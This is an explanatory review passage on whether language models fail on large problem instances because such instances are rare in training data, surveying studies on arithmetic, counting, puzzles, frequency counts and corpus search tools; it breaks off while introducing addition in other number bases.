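# Do Language Models Reason Worse on Large Problem Instances That Are Rare in Their Training Data?

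## The question and the competing explanations

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often solve a small version of a problem but fail on a larger version with the same rules. Researchers disagree about why. Larger problems take more work, but the amount of work is a poor guide to whether a model will solve them. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on puzzles including the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The model almost always solved it with five disks, which takes at least 31 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own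 agent is there too. The model failed with three pairs, even though the solution has only 11 moves.

Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the web has few examples of the larger River Crossing puzzles, so the model had rarely encountered them in training. This was a guess, because they did not have the training data. The general claim, the *rarity hypothesis*, is that the rarity of large instances in the training data lowers accuracy on them beyond any drop caused by the extra work they need. Large instances nearly always need more work, so anyone who blames rarity has to show that some of the drop remains after accounting for that work.

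This is a narrower question than whether models can reason at all. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) discusses models' failures on the Apple team's puzzles alongside gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a famous open problem that an OpenAI model solved in one attempt in May 2026. A model can achieve such results and still fail at a children's puzzle once the puzzle is large enough.

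### Terms

An *instance* is one case of a problem, such as 37 × 24 or the Tower of Hanoi with 8 disks. The *size parameter* is the number that determines an instance's size, such as its digit count, disk count or list length. In a *size sweep*, a researcher gradually raises that number while keeping the rules fixed, and records the model's accuracy at each size.

One step up in size adds more work in some problems than in others. The Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks needs 2^*n* − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the work, and ten disks need 1,023 moves. Checker Jumping, another of the Apple team's puzzles, involves swapping two rows of *n* checkers and needs (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, or 120 for ten checkers a side. The work of adding two numbers grows in proportion to their number of digits, while the work of long multiplication grows with the square of the number of digits.

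Models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "preposterous" might be split into "prepo", "ster" and "ous" (Chang and Bergen, 2023, *Language Model Behavior*). Numbers are split too. OpenAI's GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, while Google's Gemma 3 uses a separate token for each digit, according to *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026).

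Developers first train a model on a very large collection of text, much of it from the web, to predict each token from the tokens before it. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the model so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The *training distribution* is the mix of text in that collection, meaning what kinds of things occur in it and how often. Developers then do shorter rounds of *post-training*, in which they show the model good answers or reward it for producing them.

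A *chain of thought* is the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer, and a *reasoning model* is a model trained to write a long chain of thought first. Models can handle much larger problems when they write out intermediate steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought (2026)* reports that without written steps, most models get more than 90% of three-digit multiplications right, but even frontier models can't do five-digit ones. The problem size at which accuracy collapses therefore depends on the model and the conditions under which it is tested.

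### Four reasons why accuracy might fall

The case for rarity starts from the training task. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argue that a system built to predict web text will keep traces of that origin even when someone uses it for arithmetic. It has had more practice on common tasks, for one thing. It also leans towards common answers, for a reason that they set out with Bayes' rule. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to

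P(input | output) × P(output),

and the second factor is simply how common the output is as a piece of text. In a deterministic task only one output fits the input, so the first factor should be zero for every wrong answer and commonness should not matter. But a model's estimates are never that clean. Several wrong answers keep a little probability, and the more common ones then have an advantage. (McCoy and colleagues do not claim that a model literally computes these two factors.) When they asked GPT-4 to count a string of 29 letters it answered 30, a number that turns up much more often in text.

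If rarity lowers accuracy, a model should do better on a common instance than on a rare one of the same size that requires the same steps. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, a formula with no particular use, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning (2022)* found a strong correlation, across many instances, between a model's accuracy on an instance and how often the numbers in it occur in the training data.

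Error accumulation could explain worse performance on large instances without reference to the training data. If a model has the right method but occasionally slips, the chance of at least one error grows with the number of steps. This explanation predicts that accuracy falls as the number of steps rises, that errors show little pattern, and that accuracy is equal on rare and common instances that need the same number of steps. Some of the evidence fits these predictions. When Bie and colleagues had frontier models add long numbers, mistakes in borderline carries (columns that sum to 9 or 10) behaved largely like independent random failures.

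Large instances may also be intrinsically harder, with more difficult steps as well as more of them. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking (2025)*, a reply to the Apple paper, points out that each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes a trivial decision, whereas a planning puzzle may offer many possible moves at every turn, most of them bad. On this view, the number of moves doesn't measure difficulty, so the 31 moves of one puzzle can't be compared with the 11 of the other. If intrinsic difficulty is the cause, the error rate per step should rise, and accuracy should depend on the structure of the instance even when size is fixed. In *Close enough? (2026)*, a study of multiplication errors, the small model Qwen3.5-2B did best on products with no carries, and its accuracy fell as carries increased among products of the same length. *Beyond Accuracy (2026)* reports that large numbers are manageable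 in addition but intractable in multiplication. Frontier models stayed above 50% accuracy through eight-digit multiplication, and every model failed at fifteen digits.

The test itself may also be at fault. A 15-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 32,767 moves, and a model that has to list them all may reach its output limit even if it can solve the puzzle. The *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* describes a preliminary check in which several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, instead had to write a short program that prints the moves. They did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. Grading errors can be harder to notice. Bie and colleagues strip the commas from a model's answer before they check it. A grader without that step would mark "1,234" wrong when the correct answer is 1234, and since commas appear only in numbers of four digits or more, the model would seem to fail on large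 instances.

If the test is faulty, repairing it should restore accuracy without any change to the model. This prediction is useful, but the repair can also change the task. Writing a well-known program for the Tower of Hanoi is different from working through thousands of moves step by step, so the recovery on 15 disks does not show that the models can carry out the moves themselves.

More than one explanation can be true. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, found that two of them apply to decoding shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 takes the most steps to decode, because smaller shifts need less counting and larger ones can be decoded by counting the other way. It is also by far the most common shift on the web, because forums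 use it to hide spoilers. As the shift rose from 1 to 12, GPT-4's accuracy generally fell, as expected if errors accumulate over the steps. At 13 its accuracy jumped, which can only be explained by how common that shift is. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends.

Most size sweeps have no such exception. Their larger instances are at once rarer, longer, often harder, and closer to the limits of the test.

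### The weak and the strong form of the rarity hypothesis

In its weak form, the rarity hypothesis is only that a model is less accurate on rare instances than the extra work they require would explain. McCoy and colleagues make this kind of claim. They state explicitly that rare cases are harder for a model but not impossible, and that better prompting can raise accuracy on them considerably.

The strong form, or *fallback hypothesis*, adds that the model changes its method, using an exact procedure on familiar instances and switching on rare ones to a rule of thumb that gives a plausible or approximate answer. The two forms predict different mistakes. If the method stays the same, the model should make its usual errors on rare instances, such as a lost carry or a letter one place off, only more often. If the method changes, we should see different kinds of errors. For example, a long product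 might have the right number of digits and the right first and last digits, but wrong digits in between.

The strong form can explain a drop in accuracy only if the general rule the model falls back on is a bad one. Someone who knows 12 × 12 by heart and works out 37 × 24 on paper also falls back on a general rule, but long multiplication is exact for any pair of numbers, common or rare. A model that switched to an exact algorithm whenever an instance was unfamiliar would gain from doing so, and only slips would limit its accuracy.

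A model may also fall back on a memorized answer instead of a rule of thumb. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning (2021)* describes an early case in which OpenAI's GPT-3 correctly added 12345678 and 87654321 to get 99999999. When the last digit of the second number was removed, GPT-3 gave the same answer, although the correct sum was 21111110. The paper speculates that the first sum appears often on the internet and the second does not. If so, GPT-3 gave the answer to a similar, more common question rather than estimating.

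Shortcuts are not confined to rare instances. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied the internal workings of four open models as they answered short arithmetic problems without a chain of thought. In Llama 3 8B, tested on numbers up to 1,000, they found neurons that each respond to a simple numerical pattern. One of them favours answers between 150 and 180 when the result of a subtraction lies in that range. For 226 − 68, many weak effects like this add up to the right answer, 158. They call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics", and the models used it even on small problems that they got right. Models like these have no exact method to abandon. On a large instance, their shortcuts could fail to cover the case, which would look much the same from outside as what the fallback hypothesis describes but would have a different cause.

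### Why lookup cannot explain success on long numbers

The crudest version of the rarity idea is that a model stores the sums it has seen and looks up the answers. This can't work for long numbers because there are too many possible pairs. There are 90 two-digit numbers, from 10 to 99, so there are 90 × 90 = 8,100 ordered pairs of them. For *d*-digit numbers the count is (9 × 10^(*d* − 1))², which gives 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers and 8.1 × 10^19 pairs of ten-digit numbers.

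Chang and Bergen put the largest training collections of their time at about 1.5 trillion tokens. If a collection of that size contained only ten-digit additions, and each sum took up just one token, which is impossibly few, it would cover at most one in 54 million of the possible pairs of ten-digit numbers. A collection a hundred times larger would cover at most one in 540,000.

Searches of real training data turn up few matches even for much shorter sums. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, searched the model's training data for 2,000 three-digit additions from its test and found 17 (0.8%). GPT-3 got 80.2% of three-digit additions right. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) compared test sums with the public post-training data of the open model Olmo 3 and found little exact overlap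 for those with four or six digits. Dalton notes that such sums may still have appeared in the pretraining data. That collection is much larger and may well contain more of the four-digit sums, but it cannot contain more than a tiny fraction of the ten-digit ones.

Almost every long sum is new to a model, including the ones it gets right. If rarity explains the failures, something more general than the individual sum has to be rare. It could be the length, if the training data contain few additions of ten-digit numbers. It could also be the format, such as long numbers written without commas, or the procedure for adding them.

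*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) provides direct evidence that procedures matter. It estimated how much each of 5 million training documents influenced the answers of two models made by the company Cohere. The most influential documents contained the answers to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. They almost never contained the answer to a mathematical question, even when it appeared somewhere in the 5 million. A document that influenced the answer to one mathematical question tended to influence the answers to others that required the same procedure with different numbers. The influential documents often showed how to do the calculation, in formulas or in code.

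Parts of a procedure can also be rare. In 55555 + 44446 the carry runs through every column, and such long cascades seldom come up in random sums. The deepest make up about 3 in 10,000 ten-digit problems. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers (2024)* describes small models trained on at most 4 million examples, though five-digit addition alone has 10 billion possible questions. The initial model failed on cascading carries. The researchers then made cascades and other unusual cases much more frequent in the training data, and the models' prediction error went down. Difficulty may have played a part, since extra practice would presumably also help with cases that are hard for other reasons. But the change made a pattern of carrying less rare, while nearly every individual sum was still new to the models.

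## Measuring how rare an instance is

Testing the rarity hypothesis requires a measure of rarity. For 23 × 18 = 414, a researcher could count how often the whole product appears in the training data, how often the number 23 appears, how often 23 and 18 appear close together, or how many products of two-digit numbers there are in total. For a puzzle, the researcher could also search for its wording. An instance can be common by one measure and rare by another, since 23 appears in many dates and prices that give a model no practice at multiplying it.

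### What each count can show

Counting how often a whole instance appears in the training data shows whether a model could have memorized the answer. This is useful for small problems and for checking whether test questions have leaked into the training data. It is of little use for large problems, because almost every long sum is new to the model.

Counts of single numbers work well for two-digit numbers, which all occur often but at very different rates. They work badly for long numbers, because most of the 9 billion ten-digit numbers will occur rarely or never. Counting numbers that occur together comes closer to measuring how often a calculation appears, since a passage with 23, 18 and 414 within a few words of each other may well be a multiplication, though it may also be a row in a table of prices.

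The count that best fits the rarity hypothesis is the number of problems of a given size in the training data, such as all additions of ten-digit numbers. It is informative even when every individual sum is new to the model. But researchers have to decide whether to include sums set out in columns, in computer code, or in words. On its own, this count also can't separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty.

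Searching for a puzzle's wording shows whether the puzzle is familiar, but not whether a particular size of it is. The search can also miss versions of the puzzle that are worded differently. For example, River Crossing retells an old puzzle about jealous husbands and their wives, and a search for "actors" and "agents" would not find the older version.

### The 2022 study of number frequencies

Much of the later work builds on *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, by Yasaman Razeghi and three colleagues. They tested three models from the research group EleutherAI: GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and two smaller GPT-Neo models. EleutherAI had published the training data, an 800-gigabyte collection of English text called the Pile, which let the researchers count how often each whole number of fewer than seven digits appeared in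 it, and how often numbers and units of time appeared within five words of each other.

Two of the eleven tasks were multiplication and addition, with a first number below 100 and a second from 1 to 50, which gave 5,000 questions per task. Two more used the same numbers but replaced "times" or "plus" with "#", so the model had to work out the operation from solved examples. The other seven were conversions between units of time, such as minutes to seconds. Each prompt contained 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16 solved examples.

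For each task the researchers ranked the terms by frequency and calculated a *performance gap*:

Δ = accuracy on the most frequent 10% − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

They did this separately for each way of counting. When they ranked by the first number alone, the gap compared roughly the ten commonest numbers with the ten rarest. These are some of the results for GPT-J, with accuracy in percent and gaps in percentage points:

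| Task | Solved examples | Accuracy | Gap by first number | Gap by both numbers | Gap by first number and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9 | 77.6 | 79.3 | 89.9 |
| Multiplication with "#" | 16 | 11.0 | 39.6 | 38.7 | 42.6 |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2 | 16.8 | 21.7 | 21.9 |
| Addition | 16 | 88.6 | 16.4 | 27.3 | 31.0 |
| Addition with "#" | 16 | 26.2 | 38.5 | 47.2 | 49.9 |

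The largest gap, 89.9 points, means GPT-J got at least 89.9% of the most frequent group right and at most 10.1% of the least frequent group. Among the time conversions, the largest gap was 82.7 points, for minutes to seconds with 16 examples. Converting decades to years, which only takes adding a zero, had no gap once the model had 8 examples.

The size of a gap also depends on how good the model is at the task. A model that gets everything wrong or everything right has no gap. This may partly explain why the smaller GPT-Neo models, which were less accurate overall, showed a weaker effect.

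Even the "rare" numbers in this study occurred millions of times in the Pile, because the researchers chose from the 200 most frequent numbers. They were comparing common numbers with very common ones, so a simple lack of exposure is an odd explanation for such a large difference in accuracy. The study also provides no direct evidence about large instances, since neither number in a question had more than two digits.

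The models date from 2021, and the result is best read as history, not as a description of current models.

### Later studies of open corpora

*Pythia* (2023) introduced a family of models of different sizes, all trained on the same public data in the same order, with copies saved throughout training. Using these copies, it repeated the arithmetic test and counted only the text each copy had seen so far. In multiplication, the accuracy gap between the most and least frequent numbers widened as training went on. Frequency and accuracy were linked mainly in the larger models. Models below 1 billion parameters did badly whatever the frequency, even with 16 solved examples.

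Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, extended the approach to other abilities. They counted how often phrases from a question and related phrases from its answer occurred together in a training document, then tested whether these counts correlated with the probabilities that Pythia models gave to answers. The rank correlation was above 0.35 for trivia questions. They found no significant correlation for GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, with either Pythia or the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models.

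That could mean mathematical ability depends less on frequency than factual recall does. But the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems, so the result is weak evidence about models that are good at maths. Phrase counts may also be the wrong measure. If models learn procedures from documents that use different numbers, as Ruis and colleagues found, searching for a problem's phrases will miss most of the relevant documents.

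Wang and colleagues also varied the wording of the instructions. An OLMo model answered 29% of the trivia questions correctly when the instructions resembled its training data, and 10% when they did not. On GSM8K, it scored slightly higher with the unfamiliar wording, 7.9% against 6.3%.

Results can depend heavily on the choice of count. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examined how OLMo models link pairs such as a country and its currency. A score for how well a simple linear formula captures the link had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the two terms occurred together, but only 0.66 and 0.59 with how often each occurred by itself. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) made a similar comparison for the newer OLMo 3 7B and got a different order. The correlation was 0.57 for the frequency of the second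 term, 0.46 for joint occurrence, and not significant for the frequency of the first term. Both papers studied facts rather than arithmetic, but in either case a researcher who tries many counts and reports the best one will probably find a correlation.

A low count can also miss training examples that present the same instance in another form. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that an OLMo model recalled frequent facts more reliably, but in many languages it got a substantial number of rare facts right, mostly because it had learned them in another language. Similarly, a count of "23 × 18" would miss "twenty-three times eighteen".

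### Searching trillions of words

Reading a whole corpus for every query would take too long, so search tools build an index first. *Infini-gram* (2024) sorts every position in a corpus by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. All occurrences of a phrase then sit next to each other, and the distance between the first and the last gives the count. Its indexes cover 5 trillion tokens, and a count can take less than 20 milliseconds. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compresses the index to 44% of the size of the text and covers 46 terabytes, including the Pile and three web crawls from early 2025.

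Both tools find only exact matches, so "23 × 18", "23*18" and "23 times 18" need separate searches. A search for "23" in raw text also finds the middle of 1234. Wang and colleagues found that infini-gram's approximate method for counting pairs sometimes missed rare pairs, which matter most here, so they switched to another search tool, *What's In My Big Data?*, for those.

*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) can search 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds and find matches with changed, added or missing words. Such inexact matching should help with reworded puzzles, but it may be less useful for arithmetic, where changing 23 to 24 makes a different problem.

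Another tool, *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), finds passages in a model's training data that match its output word for word. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables, and it did poorly on passages longer than 15 tokens because each new name interrupted the match. Changing the characters in a puzzle would presumably cause the same problem.

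None of these tools is well suited to counting problems by size, which requires searching for a pattern, such as any ten digits followed by a plus sign and any ten digits. Standard programs can do this, but they don't scale to trillions of tokens, according to a comparison by Yoneda and colleagues. The alternatives are to make one slow pass through the whole corpus or to search a random sample, which may contain too few large problems for a useful count.

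### Why current models are harder to measure

All of this requires the training data, which the companies behind the best-known models don't publish. Researchers therefore often count in an open corpus and hope that it resembles the training data. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025), for example, used counts from Dolma, the Allen Institute's open corpus, to study Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, though nobody outside those companies knows how much the models' training data overlap with it. Even for an open model, the corpus used for counting may differ from the training data. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) used an index of one version of Dolma for OLMo 2 and warned that the model's training mix was different.

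A stand-in of this kind is probably reasonable for everyday words and small numbers, which are common in any large sample of the web. It is riskier for mathematics, because developers now add large amounts of *synthetic data*, which is text generated by a program or another model. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists the data used in the model's midtraining, a stage of 100 billion tokens between the main training and post-training. Synthetic maths sets make up at least 19% of it. One of these sets, reused from OLMo 2, has 10.7 billion tokens, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists its parts, including 6.48 billion tokens of TinyGSM-MIND. These figures don't show how large the problems are, so counting the ten-digit sums, for example, would require searching the data.

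Reinforcement learning makes web counts even less reliable. In this form of post-training, a model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. The problems often come from a generator that can produce any number of them at any size. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley et al., 2025) provides more than 100 such generators. On its easy setting, the shift cipher generator allows any shift from 1 to 25. If it draws the shifts evenly, a model trained on its puzzles gets as much practice with a shift of 12 as with 13, although 13 is by far the most common on the web.

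Developers use these generators. NVIDIA trained *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) with Reasoning Gym, as part of a collection of 21 training environments. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) reports how many puzzles of each size an experiment used. For zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues which person has which characteristics, there were 1,200 training puzzles with six people and five characteristics, and 1,200 with seven people and six characteristics. Few people would post thousands of puzzles that size online, but a developer can use a generator to make them as common in the training data as they like.

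Sometimes the mix of instance sizes isn't fixed before training. In one experiment, Stojanovski and colleagues trained a model to spell words backwards, starting with three letters and moving to longer words once its score passed 70%. How often it trained on each length therefore depended on how quickly it learned. In reinforcement learning, the model also generates the worked solutions it learns from, so they are not in any corpus a researcher could search beforehand.

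A web count can miss copies of an instance in a model's post-training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its earlier training data for puzzles from ZebraLogic, a test of zebra puzzles. They found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test in the reinforcement learning data, an error the developers have since fixed. Most of the other close matches were far easier puzzles, so anyone who looked only at those would have concluded that hard zebra puzzles were rare in the model's training.

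### Why a correlation is not enough

Suppose that a researcher has good counts and finds that accuracy rises with frequency. Rarity may still not be the cause, because common numbers differ from rare ones in other ways. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found that digits in OLMo 2's training corpus closely follow Benford's law, by which a number's first digit is *d* with probability

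log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*).

That gives about 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. Small numbers are common, and they are also easier to multiply. The ten most frequent numbers in the 2022 study probably included 1, 2 and 10, which are very easy to multiply by. Part of the 77.6-point gap may therefore come from a difference in difficulty.

GPT-J's accuracy on products of 24 and products of 23 differed by more than 20 points, and size can't explain the gap because the two numbers are adjacent. But 24 has many divisors, while 23 is prime. Having many divisors is one reason people use 24 so often, for instance to divide up the day, and it may also make 24 easier to multiply.

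The rarity hypothesis concerns how often a question appears in the training data, but how often its answer appears might also matter. Shao and colleagues gave six open models questions whose correct answers contained all ten digits equally often, and the models wrote too many small digits. A model that learned this bias from its training data would be right more often when the correct digit is small, however much practice it has had with the problem.

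Nikankin and colleagues found that GPT-J uses the same kind of "bag of heuristics" as Llama 3, so its accuracy on a number may also depend on how well these heuristics cover that number. They could cover frequent numbers better because those numbers appeared more often in training, or because they fit simpler patterns, and a correlation alone doesn't show which. Razeghi and colleagues stated that they were not making a causal claim, and recommended experiments that change the training data.

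*Pythia* reports such an experiment, with pronouns instead of numbers. The researchers restarted four models from 21 billion tokens before the end of training and repeated the rest on the same text in the same order, except that feminine pronouns replaced masculine ones. The retrained models gave fewer stereotyped answers on a test of gender bias. Since only the pronouns had changed, their frequency must have caused the difference. An arithmetic version would make certain numbers or problem sizes rarer and leave everything else unchanged.

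*Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (Marques, Cesar and colleagues, 2026) describes software for smaller experiments of this sort. The software gives small models further training on the 81 sums of two single-digit numbers, with correct or deliberately false answers, and holds some sums back for testing. A researcher can change how often each sum appears. The manual reports no results. Outsiders can't rerun the training of large commercial models, so they have to compare common and rare instances of the same size instead.

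## Separating rarity from size

Larger numbers are usually rarer in ordinary text. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that small integers, round numbers and common dates dominate the numbers in training text, while long numbers are scarce. If a model does worse on ten-digit sums than on two-digit sums, either rarity or the extra work could explain the drop, and testing more problems of the same sizes won't show which does. A researcher has to find large instances that are common or small ones that are rare.

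### A two-by-two design

The simplest remedy is to test four groups of instances: small and common, small and rare, large and common, large and rare. Within each size, the common and rare instances should need the same steps and take up about the same number of tokens. The accuracies below are invented. They show what a researcher might find, in percent, under four different explanations:

| What lowers accuracy | Small, common | Small, rare | Large, common | Large, rare |
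|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size only | 95 | 95 | 60 | 60 |
| Rarity only | 95 | 60 | 95 | 60 |
| Size and rarity, separately | 95 | 80 | 75 | 60 |
| Mainly rarity, and only on large instances | 95 | 95 | 90 | 60 |

An ordinary size sweep mostly compares small, common instances with large, rare ones. It would show a drop from 95% to 60% in every row, so it would not distinguish between these explanations.

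The rarity hypothesis predicts an accuracy gap between common and rare large instances. That gap is 0 points if only size matters, and 35, 15 and 30 points in the other rows. A gap of zero would count against rarity but would not show which other explanation is right, because error accumulation, harder steps and an output limit that cuts off long answers would all lower accuracy on large instances, whether common or rare.

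In the last row, rarity seems to do no harm until the instance is large. This fits the fallback hypothesis, but a model that never changes its method can produce a similar pattern if its error rate per step is slightly higher on rare instances. Suppose it gets each step right 99% of the time on common instances and 97% of the time on rare ones. On a three-step problem, its accuracy would be 97% and 91%, a gap of 6 points. On a 20-step problem, it would be 82% and 54%, a gap of about 27 points.

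Rarity is hard to separate from size because hardly any large instances, such as ten-digit sums, are common in training data. Researchers instead compare numbers of similar size that differ in frequency, or change the notation or rules to make the same work unfamiliar, for example by relabeling the disks in the Tower of Hanoi. These tests measure the effect of a different kind of rarity from that of large instances. If a model adds worse in base 9 than in base 10, it is more plausible that having seen few ten-digit sums also hurts its accuracy, but the base 9 result does not prove this.

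### Counting to 29 and to 30

Counting is a useful test because larger numbers are not always rarer. People write 30 far more often than 29, although a list of 30 items takes slightly more work to count. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lists of 1 to 100 items, with 30 lists of each length, and asked how many items there were. Some lists repeated a single character and others contained different words. The researchers used the first billion words of C4, a public collection of web text, to estimate how common each number is.

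They then calculated the rank correlation of accuracy with the number's size and, separately, with its frequency. They ignored the sign, so 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two rankings match perfectly or are exactly reversed.

| Model and listed items | Accuracy and frequency | Accuracy and size |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, characters | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4, words | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| GPT-3.5, characters | 0.84 | 0.81 |
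| GPT-3.5, words | 0.74 | 0.57 |

Frequency was a better predictor than size in all four tests, though only narrowly for GPT-3.5 on characters. Because frequency and size are related, McCoy and colleagues also ran regressions, which estimate the effect of each while holding the other constant. Frequency had a clear effect in every regression, while size had one only for characters.

Their most direct test compared numbers of nearly the same size. They picked out every number that was at least twice as common as each of the four numbers closest to it. For each one, they gave the models 100 lists of that length and 25 lists of each of the four neighbouring lengths, so the common and rare groups had the same number of lists and the same average length. Both models were much more accurate on the common numbers. For example, *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4's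 accuracy was 97% when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29.

Extra work can't explain why GPT-4 scored higher on lists of 30 items than on lists of 29, but the higher score doesn't show that it counted them better. A model that answered "30" for every list of roughly that length would get every list of 30 right and every list of 29 wrong. The preference for common answers that McCoy and colleagues derived from Bayes' rule would have this effect. The counting test is therefore good evidence that a rare *answer* lowers accuracy, but weaker evidence that a lack of practice with a particular list length does.

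The researchers also varied how common the listed items were by replacing letters with emojis and common words with rare ones. These changes had mostly small effects, and not always in the expected direction.

In a later version of the work, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested word counting on a larger set of models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Accuracy often jumped at multiples of ten. Frequency again predicted accuracy better than size did for every model except Llama 3. For Claude 3 Opus, the correlations were 0.85 with frequency and 0.66 with size.

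Newer models still make strange counting errors, but the frequency of the number explains them less well. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models lists of 3 to 15 items and asked them to reply with only the count. The models included versions of Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1. Qwen 2.5 32B correctly counted every list of 10 common words but only 5% of the lists of 11, for which it tended to answer 12.

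The researchers counted integers in 50,000 documents from OLMo's training mix. Over all list lengths, a number's frequency correlated with accuracy at 0.66, but for lists of eight or more items the correlation was −0.12. Most of the overall correlation may therefore have come from the shortest lists, where rarity and size are again confounded because these lists are easy to count and also have the most common answers. However, the −0.12 figure is very imprecise because it is based on only eight list lengths.

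All seven models counted lists of random strings more accurately than lists of common words, by 7 to 24 percentage points, so unfamiliar items did not make counting harder. When Ait Hou and colleagues had three of the models write out the items before giving the total, accuracy rose to 97–100%. They also trained a *probe*, a simple formula that estimates the count from a model's internal activity. The probe recovered the right count in 85% to 96% of the cases where the models answered wrongly. This suggests that the errors arose largely when the model turned its count into an answer, which is the step that a bias towards particular numbers would affect. The one reasoning model in the group, a Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, still did much worse on odd list lengths than on even ones.

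### Common and rare versions of the same task

Comparing common and rare versions of a task avoids some of the trouble with answers. In Pig Latin, a children's word game, players move a word's opening consonants to the end and add "ay", so "frog" becomes "ogfray". Players disagree about what to add to words that start with a vowel. In the Pile, the public training collection that the 2022 study of number frequencies also used, McCoy and colleagues found 68 descriptions of Pig Latin that add "way" to such words, 46 that add "ay", 26 that add "yay" and 8 that add "hay". They also invented a version that adds "say", which never appeared in the Pile.

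Adding "hay" to a word takes no more work than adding "way". Yet when the five models translated English into versions of Pig Latin with different endings, they tended to be more accurate on the more common versions, and the differences between versions were statistically significant for every model except Llama 3. The rare versions also require the models to produce rarer text, so even this comparison does not completely separate the effect of practice with a task from a bias toward common output.

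Sorting gave a similar result. The researchers estimated that alphabetical order is 150 times more common on the web than reverse alphabetical order, and all five models sorted lists of 10 to 20 words better in alphabetical order. Both versions used lists of the same length with the same words. Reverse order may still be a little harder, as it is for people, who also learn the alphabet forwards.

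All of these models answered without a long chain of thought. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, to find out whether training for reasoning removes the effect. The study left out counting and some other tasks because running so many examples on o1 would have been expensive.

The model still did better when the correct answer was common text. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. But the gap between common and rare tasks had nearly disappeared, possibly because o1-preview got nearly everything right on both. McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tasks harder. They used lists in which every word began with "i", so that the model had to compare later letters, and ciphers whose answers were improbable sentences. On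 these harder problems, o1-preview again did better on alphabetical than on reverse order, and better on a shift of 13 than on a shift of 12.

A model can also be similarly accurate on two tasks but use much more reasoning on one. For example, o1-preview got 100% right when forming acronyms from the first letters of words, a common task, and 99.9% right when using the second letters, a rare one, but it wrote far more tokens before answering the rare version. When accuracy is near 100%, a researcher can therefore also compare the length of the chain of thought, or use harder instances that the model sometimes fails.

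### Addition in other number bases

Changing the number base makes the whole procedure of addition less familiar while leaving it almost the same. In base 8, the digits run from 0 to 7 and a column carries at eight instead of ten, so 7 + 1 = 10. Anyone who understands carrying can add in base 8, with some care. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and Google's PaLM 2 on 1,000 two-digit additions in each of bases 8, 9, 10, 11 and 16.

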